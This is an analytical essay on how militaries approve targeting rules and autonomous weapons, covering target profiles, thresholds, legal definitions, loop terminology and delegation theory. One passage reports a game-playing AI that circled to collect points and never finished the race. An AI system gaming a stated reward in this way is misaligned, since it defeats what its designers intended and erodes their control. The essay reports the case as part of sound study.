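# Algorithm Approval in Military AI: How Human-Approved Decision Rules Can Lead to Autonomous Decisions

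## What is approved when a military approves an algorithm

When a military approves an algorithm, it authorises a procedure in advance and lets a machine apply it to targets that nobody has yet seen. In the more familiar kind of military authorisation, a person with the right to do so approves one particular attack. Modern armed forces use both, often on the same ship or in the same headquarters, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about how far approving a procedure can substitute for approving an attack.

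On a warship with a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles, the captain can decide whether to take each shot. An operator reports a contact, an officer looks at its track, and the captain orders the shot or withholds it. These steps take time, and a missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres a second reaches the ship in about 83 seconds. The captain may instead switch the gun to a mode in which it fires at anything fast, low and approaching. The captain has then approved a description of targets rather than any individual shot. While the mode is on, the gun fires at whatever fits that description, including a friendly aircraft that approaches fast and low.

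The best-known gun of roughly this kind is the U.S. Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and has since been adopted by more than twenty other states. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study in international law, says that Phalanx searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, with no operator input during the engagement.

### What is in a rule

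"Fire at anything fast, low and closing" is a decision rule, which is a procedure that turns sensor inputs into an action or a recommendation without a new human choice. Its target profile is the set of features that the system matches against its sensor data, here speed, height and course. Its threshold is how close the match must be before the gun fires. Activation is the moment someone switches the mode on. An engagement is the use of force against one object or person, so one activation may lead to ten engagements or to none.

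The British non-profit organisation Article 36 pointed out in its 2019 paper *Target profiles* that every weapon that finds and strikes targets by sensor needs a target profile. The simplest profile is a weight, detected by a spring. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on it, and a typical anti-vehicle mine at about 150 kilograms. These mines are meant for soldiers or tanks, but anything else heavy enough can also set them off. Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon will then miss some real targets whose sensor readings do not quite fit. A weapon with a cruder profile will hit more things that nobody meant to attack, so commanders have to be stricter about where they use it.

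Article 36 also compares sensor-triggered weapons with older ones. A gunner who fires an ordinary shell applies force to a "where and when", after a person has judged that the target is at that place at that moment. A sensor-triggered weapon applies force to a "what", and the place and time depend on what its sensor detects.

Thresholds work the same way in modern software, except that the quantity is usually a score. Suppose a program rates vehicles from 0 to 1 for their resemblance to a missile launcher, and the threshold is 0.9. A lorry that scores 0.91 is treated the same as a launcher that scores 0.99, while a real launcher that scores 0.88 is not matched. Suppose also that at this threshold the program matches 95% of launchers and wrongly matches 1% of lorries. In a desert area with 10 launchers and 20 lorries, nearly all the matches will be launchers. Near a motorway, with 10 launchers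 and 1,000 lorries, the program will match nine or ten launchers and about ten lorries, so roughly half the matches will be wrong. An approval that made sense for the desert may therefore not make sense for the motorway, even though the rule and the threshold are the same.

What a military approves depends on whether people wrote the rule by hand or a machine learned it. In a hand-written rule for the ship's gun, the code states a minimum speed, a maximum height and a range of headings. An officer with some training could read these conditions and argue about them. For a learned rule, engineers collect labelled examples, such as images of launchers and lorries, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the output matches the labels often enough. No one writes down what a launcher looks like, and the weights would mean very little to an approving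 officer. The officer can examine where the examples came from and how the software did in tests, so approval rests mostly on that evidence rather than on the rule itself. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, list the familiar weaknesses of such software: it is opaque, it depends on good data, and it tends to fail in surroundings its engineers didn't have in mind. They also note that a weapon can be autonomous without any AI; some classifications include the landmine.

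### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ship's gun meets that definition even if a sailor sits beside it with a stop button, though the directive would then call it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

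A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who designates the column on the north road has therefore selected a target. If the officer instead enters a type of tank into the seeker, they have approved a rule, even though the missile may be identical. Under the directive, homing missiles that lock on after launch remain semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. In Sari's view, the same sort of missile begins to select targets autonomously when wider release settings let the seeker pick up any member of a class within a search area.

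Diplomats in Geneva have also been working on a definition, in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no intervention by the person operating it. A system still meets the definition if a human has set the potential targets, or their characteristics, beforehand. It falls outside the definition if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The American and Geneva drafters draw the line in much the same place, because both treat the machine as doing some of the selection when humans specify only a category of target.

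On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a somewhat different text. It describes weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of killing someone by doing so, again without intervention by the operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) warns that the looser phrase "operating together" could cover a network whose sensors, analysis software and launchers change from one engagement to the next. People might have approved every component of such a network without anyone having approved the combination that fired.

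Despite agreement on the wording, there is still disagreement about the verbs. A Senate bill in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets unaided. The "or" could cover systems that automate only one of these steps. Britain took a much narrower view in 2018. By Sari's account, British diplomats held that Phalanx detects targets according to parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select them through its own reasoning. If that is right, whoever set the parameters seems to have selected the targets.

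A decision-support system produces assessments, predictions or recommendations but applies no force itself, and at least one human decision stands between its output and an attack. Examples include the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses image recognition to detect and classify objects in video and satellite pictures, and Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data to suggest targets. Like autonomous weapons, these systems can apply decision rules, as when software flags a building because a score has passed a threshold. The difference, according to Blanchard and Bruun, is that an autonomous weapon carries out generalised decisions that humans made in advance, while the user of a decision-support system still has to make the particular decision. They concede that the categories blur in practice. With the same equipment, the American Patriot air-defence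 system can run in a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has picked out, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field commonly classify systems by the human's role in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the U.S. Department of Defense's operator-supervised weapons. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

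These labels describe a person's position while the machine is running, but not when that person, or anyone else, decided what to attack. Two ships might each have a sailor at the gun's stop button. The captain of the first set the gun's profile ten minutes ago after studying the local air traffic, while the second uses a factory profile that nobody aboard has ever looked at. Both ships have a human on the loop. Similarly, an analyst who confirms targets from a computer-generated list is in the loop, even though someone else chose the threshold for including targets on that list, perhaps months earlier.

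Approved rules are easier to analyze if we separate prior control, which people exercise before a situation calls for a decision, from real-time control, which they exercise while the situation unfolds. Labels such as "out of the loop" describe only real-time control. When a cruise missile flies to fixed coordinates, a person has already chosen the building it will hit, but the human is out of the loop if no one is watching the missile or able to call it back.

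### Layers of approval

Prior control is spread over many people, who approve different things. Political leaders first decide what kinds of target their forces may attack. In NATO, the alliance's governing body, the North Atlantic Council, approves the "target sets" from which everyone below it works. For the ship, this might be permission to defend itself against missiles and aircraft.

Designers then turn "missile" into something a sensor can detect. They choose the radar, the features in the profile and the range of settings a crew can later adjust. For a learned rule, they also choose the training examples and labels. Blanchard and Bruun observe that designers and developers may have to fix generalised target types long before deployment. These engineering choices determine whether a slow helicopter can ever count as a match.

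The weapon then goes through certification, in which testers measure its performance, lawyers review it, and officials accept it for service. In the United States, some autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. These people approve the weapon's behaviour across a range of conditions rather than in any particular battle.

Commanders issue rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom their units may use force. They might forbid the gun's automatic mode in peacetime or near civil air routes. The captain or a mission planner chooses the day's settings within these rules, such as the sector the gun covers, the hours and the minimum speed. The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for radars. The planner sets the area in advance, and the weapon compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of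 hostile ones. The last step is activation, which may only require turning a switch.

At each layer down, the people giving approval know more about the actual scene but have less control over the rule. The captain can see the sky and can narrow the sector or leave the mode off, but cannot make the gun distinguish things it wasn't designed to distinguish. People at different layers can also approve something reasonable based on mistaken assumptions about each other. In the case of the friendly aircraft, the designer may have assumed that no captain would use the mode with friends nearby, while the captain may have assumed that a certified gun could tell friend from foe. The U.S. Department of Defense tries to prevent this by requiring commanders to use these weapons only in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval, which works to the extent that commanders know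 what the testing covered.

### Selecting a target as a chain of filters

Targeting without autonomous weapons is already layered in this way. Sari shows this by going through NATO's joint targeting cycle, the procedure the alliance's staffs use to choose what to attack and how.

In deliberate targeting, NATO's term for attacks planned in advance, staff start with the commander's guidance and a wide pool of candidates from the approved target sets. Suppose analysts locate what looks like an ammunition depot. They describe it, work out its function and judge how much it matters to the enemy's operations. If their file meets the standard, the depot goes on the Candidate Target List. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. In the next step, validation, reviewers consider whether the depot is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the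 rules of engagement. They then enter it on the Joint Target List, the Restricted Target List or the No-Strike List. Planners match weapons to it, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and rank it against other validated targets. The joint force commander approves the resulting Joint Prioritized Target List. The crew flying the mission must still obtain positive identification, which means confirming that what they see is the validated depot.

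Dynamic targeting is used for targets that are found too late for this process. The staff apply the same criteria in a faster, less formal sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess), and an authorized commander approves the engagement of the specific target they have found.

Sari treats target selection as the whole process of narrowing the pool of possible targets, rather than a single step in this procedure. Staff repeatedly apply political, operational, intelligence and legal filters, and they could in principle hand each filtering task to a machine. Present-day weapons take over only tasks near the end of the chain, because a munition has far less computing power and intelligence information than a headquarters. On this account, target selection is never fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon, because people chose the category of target and built the profile.

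That description of the work is fair, but it can hide how much of the target selection happens in the last few filters. A weapon like the Harpy scans its area, compares what it finds with its library and, in Sari's analysis, treats a positive match as both validation and approval. The depot went through validation, ranking, approval and identification as a known object at a known place, and at each stage somebody could open its file. A radar that the Harpy finds has no file, because people examined only the category it belongs to, perhaps very carefully, and the weapon selected that particular radar.

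The same is true of the ship's gun. Many people approved something, from the politicians who permitted defence against missiles to the sailor who turned the switch, but none approved firing at the object that has just appeared on the radar. Which of their approvals, if any, counts as the decision to attack it?

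## Whether carrying out an approved rule is still a human decision

One answer is that people still decide everything an autonomous weapon does, but they decide it in advance. Tim McFarland, who writes on the law of autonomous weapons, argued this in 2018 on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes such posts without endorsing them. He reasons that humans write the software that controls the weapon, and unless something malfunctions, that software determines what the weapon does, including whether and in what circumstances it attacks. In his view, the weapon is an object and cannot decide anything, so nobody has handed a decision over to a machine, and the control system is a means by which humans exercise control. A commander who picks an autonomous gun over a hand-operated one replaces a decision made on the spot with a procedure that humans specified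 beforehand.

### Control exercised earlier

The people who write the software are usually not the people whose decision is in question. The engineer who coded the gun's minimum target speed knew nothing of the aircraft now on the radar, and the captain who switched the gun on has probably never read the code. A commenter on McFarland's post asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture can count as the judgement that a particular object is a military objective. That seems doubtful, especially if the programmer made the choice more than ten years before the war. The link between human judgement and the decision to fire is even weaker with a learned rule, because not even the engineers wrote down the conditions for firing.

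Software determines behaviour in the sense that it determines which inputs lead to which outputs. The inputs come from the scene, and nobody knew them when approving the rule. An official who runs a lottery chooses the machine, the number of balls and the rules of the draw, but nobody decides that ticket 4,711 should win. When an official sets a speed camera to fine every driver above 80 kilometres an hour, nobody picks out the individual driver either. But the official has settled the only question that matters, which is whether driving at that speed deserves a fine.

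An approved targeting rule resembles the camera if the features in the target profile are the actual reasons for attacking, because approving the rule then largely decides each case. It is closer to the lottery if the features are only rough signs of those reasons, since part of the outcome then depends on what the weapon happens to encounter. The ship's gun falls between the two, because the captain wants to shoot down hostile missiles but the gun measures speed, height and course.

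McFarland is probably right that a machine cannot decide anything, but it doesn't follow that a human did. For example, when an official uses a lottery machine to draw a winner, neither the official nor the machine chooses who wins.

McFarland also concedes that autonomous weapons can change the character of the human decision to attack. Their users may still choose individual targets, much as they would with a manual weapon, or they may make "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on the software to apply them to each target. He counts both as human decisions to attack. The second description fits the captain, who decided to defend the ship against a certain kind of object. But deciding on a policy for missiles is different from deciding to shoot at this aircraft, even if both are human decisions. McFarland also doesn't think a policy is always enough. Attackers must still do everything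 feasible to make sure that they attack only lawful targets, and he accepts that this will sometimes take a lot of direct human involvement.

Another reader asked McFarland how people could anticipate what a learning weapon would learn, even if they controlled it up to that point. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit in advance what the weapon could learn and verify the learning software like any other program. He left open whether developers would need to foresee every change in behaviour or only keep the behaviour within acceptable limits, and whether lawyers would have to review the weapon again after each significant change or could review the learning process once. He agreed that the answers could change the debate. They matter a great deal to his own argument, because it is hard to say that humans specified a procedure earlier if it did not exist when they approved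 the weapon.

### Decisions that humans have "premade"

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), of the Dutch research institute TNO, propose a more cautious version of the idea in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They want humans to make every decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, though machines may carry out decisions that humans have "premade". They give three examples from naval warfare to show how hard it is to separate making a decision from carrying one out.

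The simplest case is a guided torpedo. A crew picks out an enemy ship and launches the torpedo, which steers itself until it hits. Few people would say that the torpedo made a moral decision on impact, because the crew had already made that decision at launch and the torpedo only calculated its course.

The next case is an intelligent mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature. If the signature belongs to one known vessel, the mine is rather like a very slow torpedo. If it fits a class of ships, the people who laid the mine chose a category, and the target is whichever ship in it sails past first. A mine may also wait for months, while a torpedo runs for minutes, and by the time it explodes the ship may be carrying prisoners or the two sides may have agreed a ceasefire. Still, the people who laid the mine chose exactly which sound would set it off, and they could have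 listened to a recording of it.

The last example is an unmanned vessel with instructions to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat. In this case, it is doubtful that the decision to attack is "premade". A sensor can measure a sound signature, but people judge whether a boat is a threat from many things, such as its course, its silence on the radio, and what happened in those waters last week. Someone, or some training process, has to turn the word "threat" into measurable features. If the commander knows and accepts those features (say, any boat that comes within 500 metres at more than 30 knots after two warnings), the vessel is not very different from the mine. If the commander has approved only the word and a classifier determines what counts as a threat, then the commander has not decided which boats to attack, even in general terms.

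Van Diggelen and colleagues leave it to expert judgement whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its commands, and they do not claim to have found a sharp boundary. Elsewhere they set a stricter test, under which a machine must show no autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. The unmanned vessel would clearly fail that test, and the mine might too.

The researchers also explain that prior control gives people time to think, but the further ahead they decide, the less accurately they know the circumstances. With real-time control, people can see the situation if someone passes the information on, but they may have only seconds to decide. The researchers recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. Before a surveillance flight, for instance, a commander might forbid a drone to fly low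 over civilians, so that nobody has to make that choice during the mission.

In one trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town, where they worked with an unarmed robot dog after an explosion in a block of flats. Several said that human control mattered to them, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions. The researchers took this as a reason to invest in prior control, in which people instruct the robot in advance. However, participants also said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, which they could not have learned from advance instructions. The impressions of eight people are limited evidence, but they suggest that soldiers would like both prior control and some control while the robot is operating.

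### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Netherlands made a version of this idea government policy, starting from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by AIV and CAVV, the government's advisory bodies on international affairs and international law. They split the "loop" of earlier debates into a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and engages a particular target, and a wider loop, which covers the whole targeting process from setting objectives to deciding to deploy. They argue that a weapon can run the narrow loop alone and still be under "meaningful human control". Campaigners had brought that phrase into the debate two years earlier, and it still had no agreed definition.

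Their wording shows how awkward the position is. They write that a deployed weapon "decides which specific target" of the programmed type to engage, but a few lines later they write that it "does not make any decisions" and only acts on human-defined rules. The second statement is their considered view, which McFarland shares.

AIV and CAVV do recognize an important change, which is that the definitive decision to use force now comes when a commander decides to deploy and activate the weapon, rather than just before an engagement. The commander therefore has to know more at that point: how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the settings leave room for false targets, and in what conditions the weapon's behavior is unpredictable. A weapon that looks for vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus if someone uses it in a town. A commander who knows this should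 not use it when civilians are in the area. The advisers are also firm that a person who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, has no meaningful control, even though they are formally in the loop.

Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), the foreign and defence ministers, accepted this advice in a letter to parliament. They also rejected any "fully autonomous" weapon, meaning one without meaningful human control even in the wider loop. By their own account no such weapon existed, and their advisers could not see why a state would want one. Rejecting only these weapons excludes very little, because almost any weapon that a commander knowingly sends after a chosen type of target would still be allowed. In questions to the cabinet that the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, later published, the green party GroenLinks said the government should insist on at least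 "on the loop" control.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach "overly permissive". They grant that it has some use in deliberate targeting but say it helps much less in dynamic targeting, because nobody has seen the targets at the planning stage. They worry most about weapons that loiter over an area for a long time, because civilians may arrive after the launch and the conditions that justified activating the weapon may no longer hold while it is still searching.

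Amoroso and Tamburrini instead propose a level of human control that varies with the situation. By default, a human would choose every target, with or without suggestions from a program. For a planned target, a program could make the selection if a human approved each attack. In that case humans have already made the targeting decision, so the person approving only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Defensive guns such as Phalanx could fire by themselves under supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini would never accept a weapon that runs without any human involvement after activation.

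Their complaint about targets of opportunity concerns whether anyone decided on the target at all, whereas the one about civilians who arrive later concerns whether an earlier decision is still a good one. A pilot who bombs a building that a family has just entered is acting on outdated information, but she still decided to bomb it.

### Weapons limited in advance

Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends the kind of weapon that Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. Wood thinks only the policy loop matters for control. He argues that if people had to be in direct control at every attack, states would have to give up anti-missile systems they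 have used for decades, and planting anti-tank mines or firing long-range artillery would look just as wrong.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still in the field. They can also set it to switch off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and load a list of markings that identify objects it must not attack. Each limit reduces the range of things the weapon might do. Wood (2025) had already made a similar point about distinction, the legal duty to direct attacks only at military targets. He says this duty governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves.

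In Wood's view, if a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a suitable weapon there, every armoured vehicle it attacks is a result of the soldier's will. He calls such a weapon "will-extending" and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems. His main example of the latter is decision-support software whose recommendations people adopt without much thought. It follows that an officer who plans an engagement carefully and then cannot intervene may have more control than one who approves each target on a screen.

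The grid-square case is persuasive because it resembles the speed camera. The soldier wants to destroy every member of the category, so he or she has nothing further to decide about any one of them. The case in which the weapon attacks a bulldozer is harder. Wood replies that the soldier knew this might happen and accepted the risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that the enemy is firing from and that may also contain civilians. That is a good reason to hold the soldier answerable for launching the weapon. But it doesn't follow that anyone decided to attack the bulldozer, and Wood himself says that people control their tools and not the outcomes.

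Wood's account also depends on users understanding a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Yet he says in his conclusion that people still control even unpredictable systems. These claims are hard to reconcile when the unpredictability comes from a learned rule whose mistakes the user cannot anticipate. Weapons that keep learning in the field had troubled McFarland's reader, but Wood excludes them because he assumes that humans have ultimate control over the program.

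### The freedom not to attack

McFarland, the Dutch advisers and Wood hold that it can be enough for people to set the rule well and use it in the right place. Some lawyers think a person must also consider the individual case. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, describe modern war as states exercising executive power against individuals. They infer that basic notions of administrative law should apply to it, chiefly the duty to exercise proper discretion.

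In English law, a housing office with discretion over whom to house may have a policy of turning away applicants who owe rent. But the officer must stay willing to listen to someone who says their case is different, perhaps because a bank's mistake caused the arrears. When an autonomous weapon applies a policy, there is no officer to hear such an exception. Lieblich and Benvenisti conclude that such weapons are unlawful.

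One can reply that administrative law has plenty of room for fixed rules, such as tax thresholds, and that no army gives a hearing to the people it shells. The law of war generally lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, without assessing how dangerous each one is. So the conclusion follows only for someone who already accepts that fighting is enough like administration, and a military lawyer may well not. (Whether particular legal judgements can come before the target is known is a separate dispute.)

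Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always choose to hold fire. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench. He could lawfully have shot at him but didn't, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. Shany and Shereshevsky take the story from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected several like it. They argue that with an autonomous weapon, nobody is left who might decide to hold fire as Orwell did, and that both the people who deploy it and the people it attacks know the outcome is fixed.

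Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that these weapons could follow the law better than soldiers do, so pointing to the weapons' accuracy does not answer their argument. Their case does not rest on compassion alone, either. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar they cite, replies to arguments from compassion that one must also count the soldiers who kill civilians on purpose. Shany and Shereshevsky say they value the open choice itself, even if someone uses it on a whim.

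Their claim that autonomous weapons apply force to the full extent that the law allows is too strong. A weapon applies force to the full extent of its target profile, which people can make much narrower than the law. A commander who leaves lorry drivers out of the profile, or decides not to use the weapon, is also using the freedom not to attack. Autonomous weapons remove the restraint that nobody planned, but much of that disappeared long ago, since a gunner who fires at a map reference twenty kilometres away cannot see the people there. This kind of restraint is also irrelevant when the target is an incoming missile with no one aboard.

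Shany and Shereshevsky's legal claim is weaker than their moral one, as they more or less acknowledge. Eric Talbot Jensen, whom they cite, argues that the law of war does not require direct human control over weapons, and they agree that it contains no explicit rule requiring it. They look for one in human rights law instead, admit that its existence there is in doubt, and would prefer states to write a new rule. They also accept that a very large reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that a weapon able to imitate human restraint would weaken it. Still, they make a point that McFarland leaves out. If a human decision to attack includes the possibility of not attacking this particular person, then a decision made last week about a category is incomplete.

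### Orders to soldiers

Soldiers also act on advance instructions, and people still regard an attack as a human decision when an officer ordered it the day before. If a commander can order a lieutenant to destroy any armour that comes down the north road tonight, it may seem that the commander can set a weapon to do the same.

How good the comparison is depends on what an order relies on. Many Western armies, and NATO as a whole, profess a doctrine called mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Under this doctrine, as *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the commander states an intent (the operation's purpose, outline method and end state), says how much risk is acceptable, and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. Australian doctrine sums this up as "what not how". The subordinate needs to understand the problem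 and has a duty to show "disciplined initiative", and each side has to trust the other's competence. Hepworth and colleagues consider whether a machine could meet these principles and answer "Yes and No" for several, because it depends on the machine's task and the people around it.

Suppose the commander's purpose was to keep a bridge open for refugees, and the first armoured vehicle down the north road is an ambulance. The lieutenant can see that the order was not meant to cover ambulances. If the next vehicles are tanks flying white flags, she can radio for instructions or hold her fire, and if she is told to shoot anyway, she can refuse, as the law would require. A weapon with a target profile for armoured vehicles will attack the ambulance and the tanks unless somebody thought of these cases beforehand.

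Designers anticipate some situations in which a weapon should not fire. According to AIV and CAVV, the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, recognises raised arms as surrender and does not fire. It would need another rule to cover a wounded man who cannot raise his arms.

In one way, the machine carries out the commander's decision more faithfully than the lieutenant does. When she fires, she adds a decision of her own, which the weapon does not. McFarland or Wood could say that this leaves the commander as the sole author of the weapon's attack. But the commander's order was never complete. Officers can write short orders because they expect the people who receive them to know what an ambulance is and to ask when something looks wrong. To give a machine an instruction with the same meaning, the commander would have to specify in advance everything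 the lieutenant would have supplied on the spot.

Soldiers often have less freedom than this suggests. A gun crew given a grid reference and a time to fire has almost nothing to interpret, and a frightened conscript is unlikely to question an order. Soldiers in these positions are not very different from a machine following a rule. But someone chose the gun crew's grid reference and time because of what was there. When a weapon is activated with only a target profile, no one has yet made that choice, and how much this matters depends on how many different things the profile could match.

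## How much choice a rule leaves to the machine

When an officer approves a target profile, people keep the right to decide on attacks, because a weapon cannot hold a right. But the officer gives up some control over which objects the weapon will attack. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied a similar split inside companies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

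### A superior and a subordinate

Aghion and Tirole explain the split with a model in which a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Each project brings the superior a profit and the subordinate a private benefit, such as easier work or a better career. For each of them, at least one project would be so bad that neither wants to choose blindly. Both investigate, and the superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while the subordinate has probability e.

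If the superior finds out what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite and can ignore the subordinate. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, since it is usually worth something to her and choosing blindly might be a disaster. If neither finds out, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the superior's chance of finding out and e is the subordinate's. With E at 0.6 and e at 0.5, the superior decides in 60% of cases, the subordinate decides in 20%, and nothing happens in the other 20%.

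Now suppose the superior signs away her right to overrule him, while E and e stay the same. He then decides whenever he is informed, which happens with probability e, or 50% of the time. The extra 30% are the cases in which both of them know the facts (E × e), the only cases in which it matters who has formal authority.

An officer who sends a Harpy to search an area for radars cannot know which enemy crew will switch its radar on, so E is zero for that choice. The expression (1 − E)e then equals e, just as it would if the officer had given up formal authority. Here e is the chance that the weapon picks up a signal it can match, and if it finds none, it does not attack. The officer may keep every formal right over the attack but has no information about the particular radar, and so no basis for using those rights.

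E is zero only for the choice of the individual radar. The officer may know a lot about the enemy's equipment and the area. Aghion and Tirole allow for organisations with many decisions, each with its own E and e, so an officer who approves a rule can keep real authority over whether to attack radars, which models to attack, and where and how long to search, but lose it over which radar the weapon hits. Supervision can raise E after launch if there is time to look. In the model, a superior checks less when a decision is urgent or when she has too many subordinates, and a sailor with a stop button and 83 seconds is in much the same position.

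### A subordinate with no interests of its own

The superior in the model has reason to worry because her subordinate has interests of his own. Her expected profit, before the cost of investigating, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. B is what she earns from her own favourite project, and α is the share of B she can expect to earn from his. The closer their interests, the closer α is to 1. A weapon has no career to advance or preference for easy work, so this reason for a low α does not apply.

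One of the main reasons for delegating to people, to motivate them, does not apply to a weapon like the Harpy. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find things out, so his superior may do better by giving up some authority. Armed forces leave the choice of target to the Harpy because a person could not find the radar in time, or could do so only at much greater risk.

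Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a machine. Their AI has probability E of learning, without effort, what every project is worth, and it then picks the one its owner would have picked. They warn, however, that someone has to define the owner's objectives and put them into digital form. In one extension, the AI sometimes picks an inferior project. This version of the AI is the most like a weapon. Something like α still applies, but here it measures how well the target profile fits what the approver wanted, and it can be low without any disloyalty.

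An inferior project in a company usually still earns something. A weapon that attacks an ambulance does far more harm than one that attacks nothing, so the model's α would be far below zero. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility as a reason for a superior to keep formal authority. Keeping that authority does not help an officer who will know nothing about the individual target, and the only remedies are a better rule or a safer place to use it.

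*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) examines the gap between what people want and what they manage to specify. It argues that a human agent has interests of their own, while an AI's goal comes from its designer and so should in principle match what the designer wants. But the designer can only give the machine a stated goal, which may differ from the intended one. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat circled, hitting targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

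Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such a gap puts the human and the machine in a contest, in which each does well by its own measure while making the other do worse. This fits software that searches for ways to score highly, but it fits the Harpy less well, because the Harpy compares signals with a library and does not look for ways to get more matches. Their explanation of the gap still applies to both kinds of system. Designers cannot think of every situation, and thinking of more of them takes time and money. Some of what designers want also cannot be put in a form the machine can use, since no sensor measures hostility, for example.

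The manufacturer, rather than the machine, has already made some of the choices that an approver leaves open. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines this for companies that use commercial language models to support business decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off, and its vendor has already limited what it will recommend. Park compared one model before and after its developer trained it towards chosen values, and found that the training made it much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. By Park's measure, reversing a recommendation that a model gives 99% of the time takes a shift about three times as large as reversing one that it gives 90% of the time.

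These were business scenarios, and a weapon's target recognition works quite differently. But the designers of the ship's gun also limited what the captain can adjust.

### Precise rules and open standards

Legal theorists draw a related distinction between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) separates them by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, as with a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour, while a standard's is decided afterwards, as when a court judges whether someone drove at a "reasonable" speed. Kaplow explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) that a law's level of detail is a separate matter. "Attack anything that emits a radar signal" is crude and "attack anything with one of these forty signatures" is detailed, but both are rules.

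Consider three orders that a commander might give to a weapon:

- "Attack the emitter at these coordinates."
- "Attack any radar on this list."
- "Attack threatening vehicles."

When the order gives coordinates, the commander has chosen the target. A crew can use the American HARM missile this way, firing it at a radar they have already identified so that it homes in on the signal. Sari says that such a missile improves its aim without selecting anything. When the order gives a list, the commander has chosen a class of targets, and the weapon finds a member of that class. When the order uses the word "threatening", it sets a standard that a person or machine still has to interpret.

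In a court, a judge does this after the event, with the facts of the case to hand. A weapon that matches features cannot wait that long. As with the unmanned vessel told to neutralise threats, the word has already become a rule by the time of launch. An officer who approved only the word gets the worst of both. Nobody will fit the standard to the individual case, and the officer does not know in advance what the rule covers. (A general-purpose language model could take the word as it stands and interpret it afresh each time. That would be closer to a true standard, with software in the place of the judge.)

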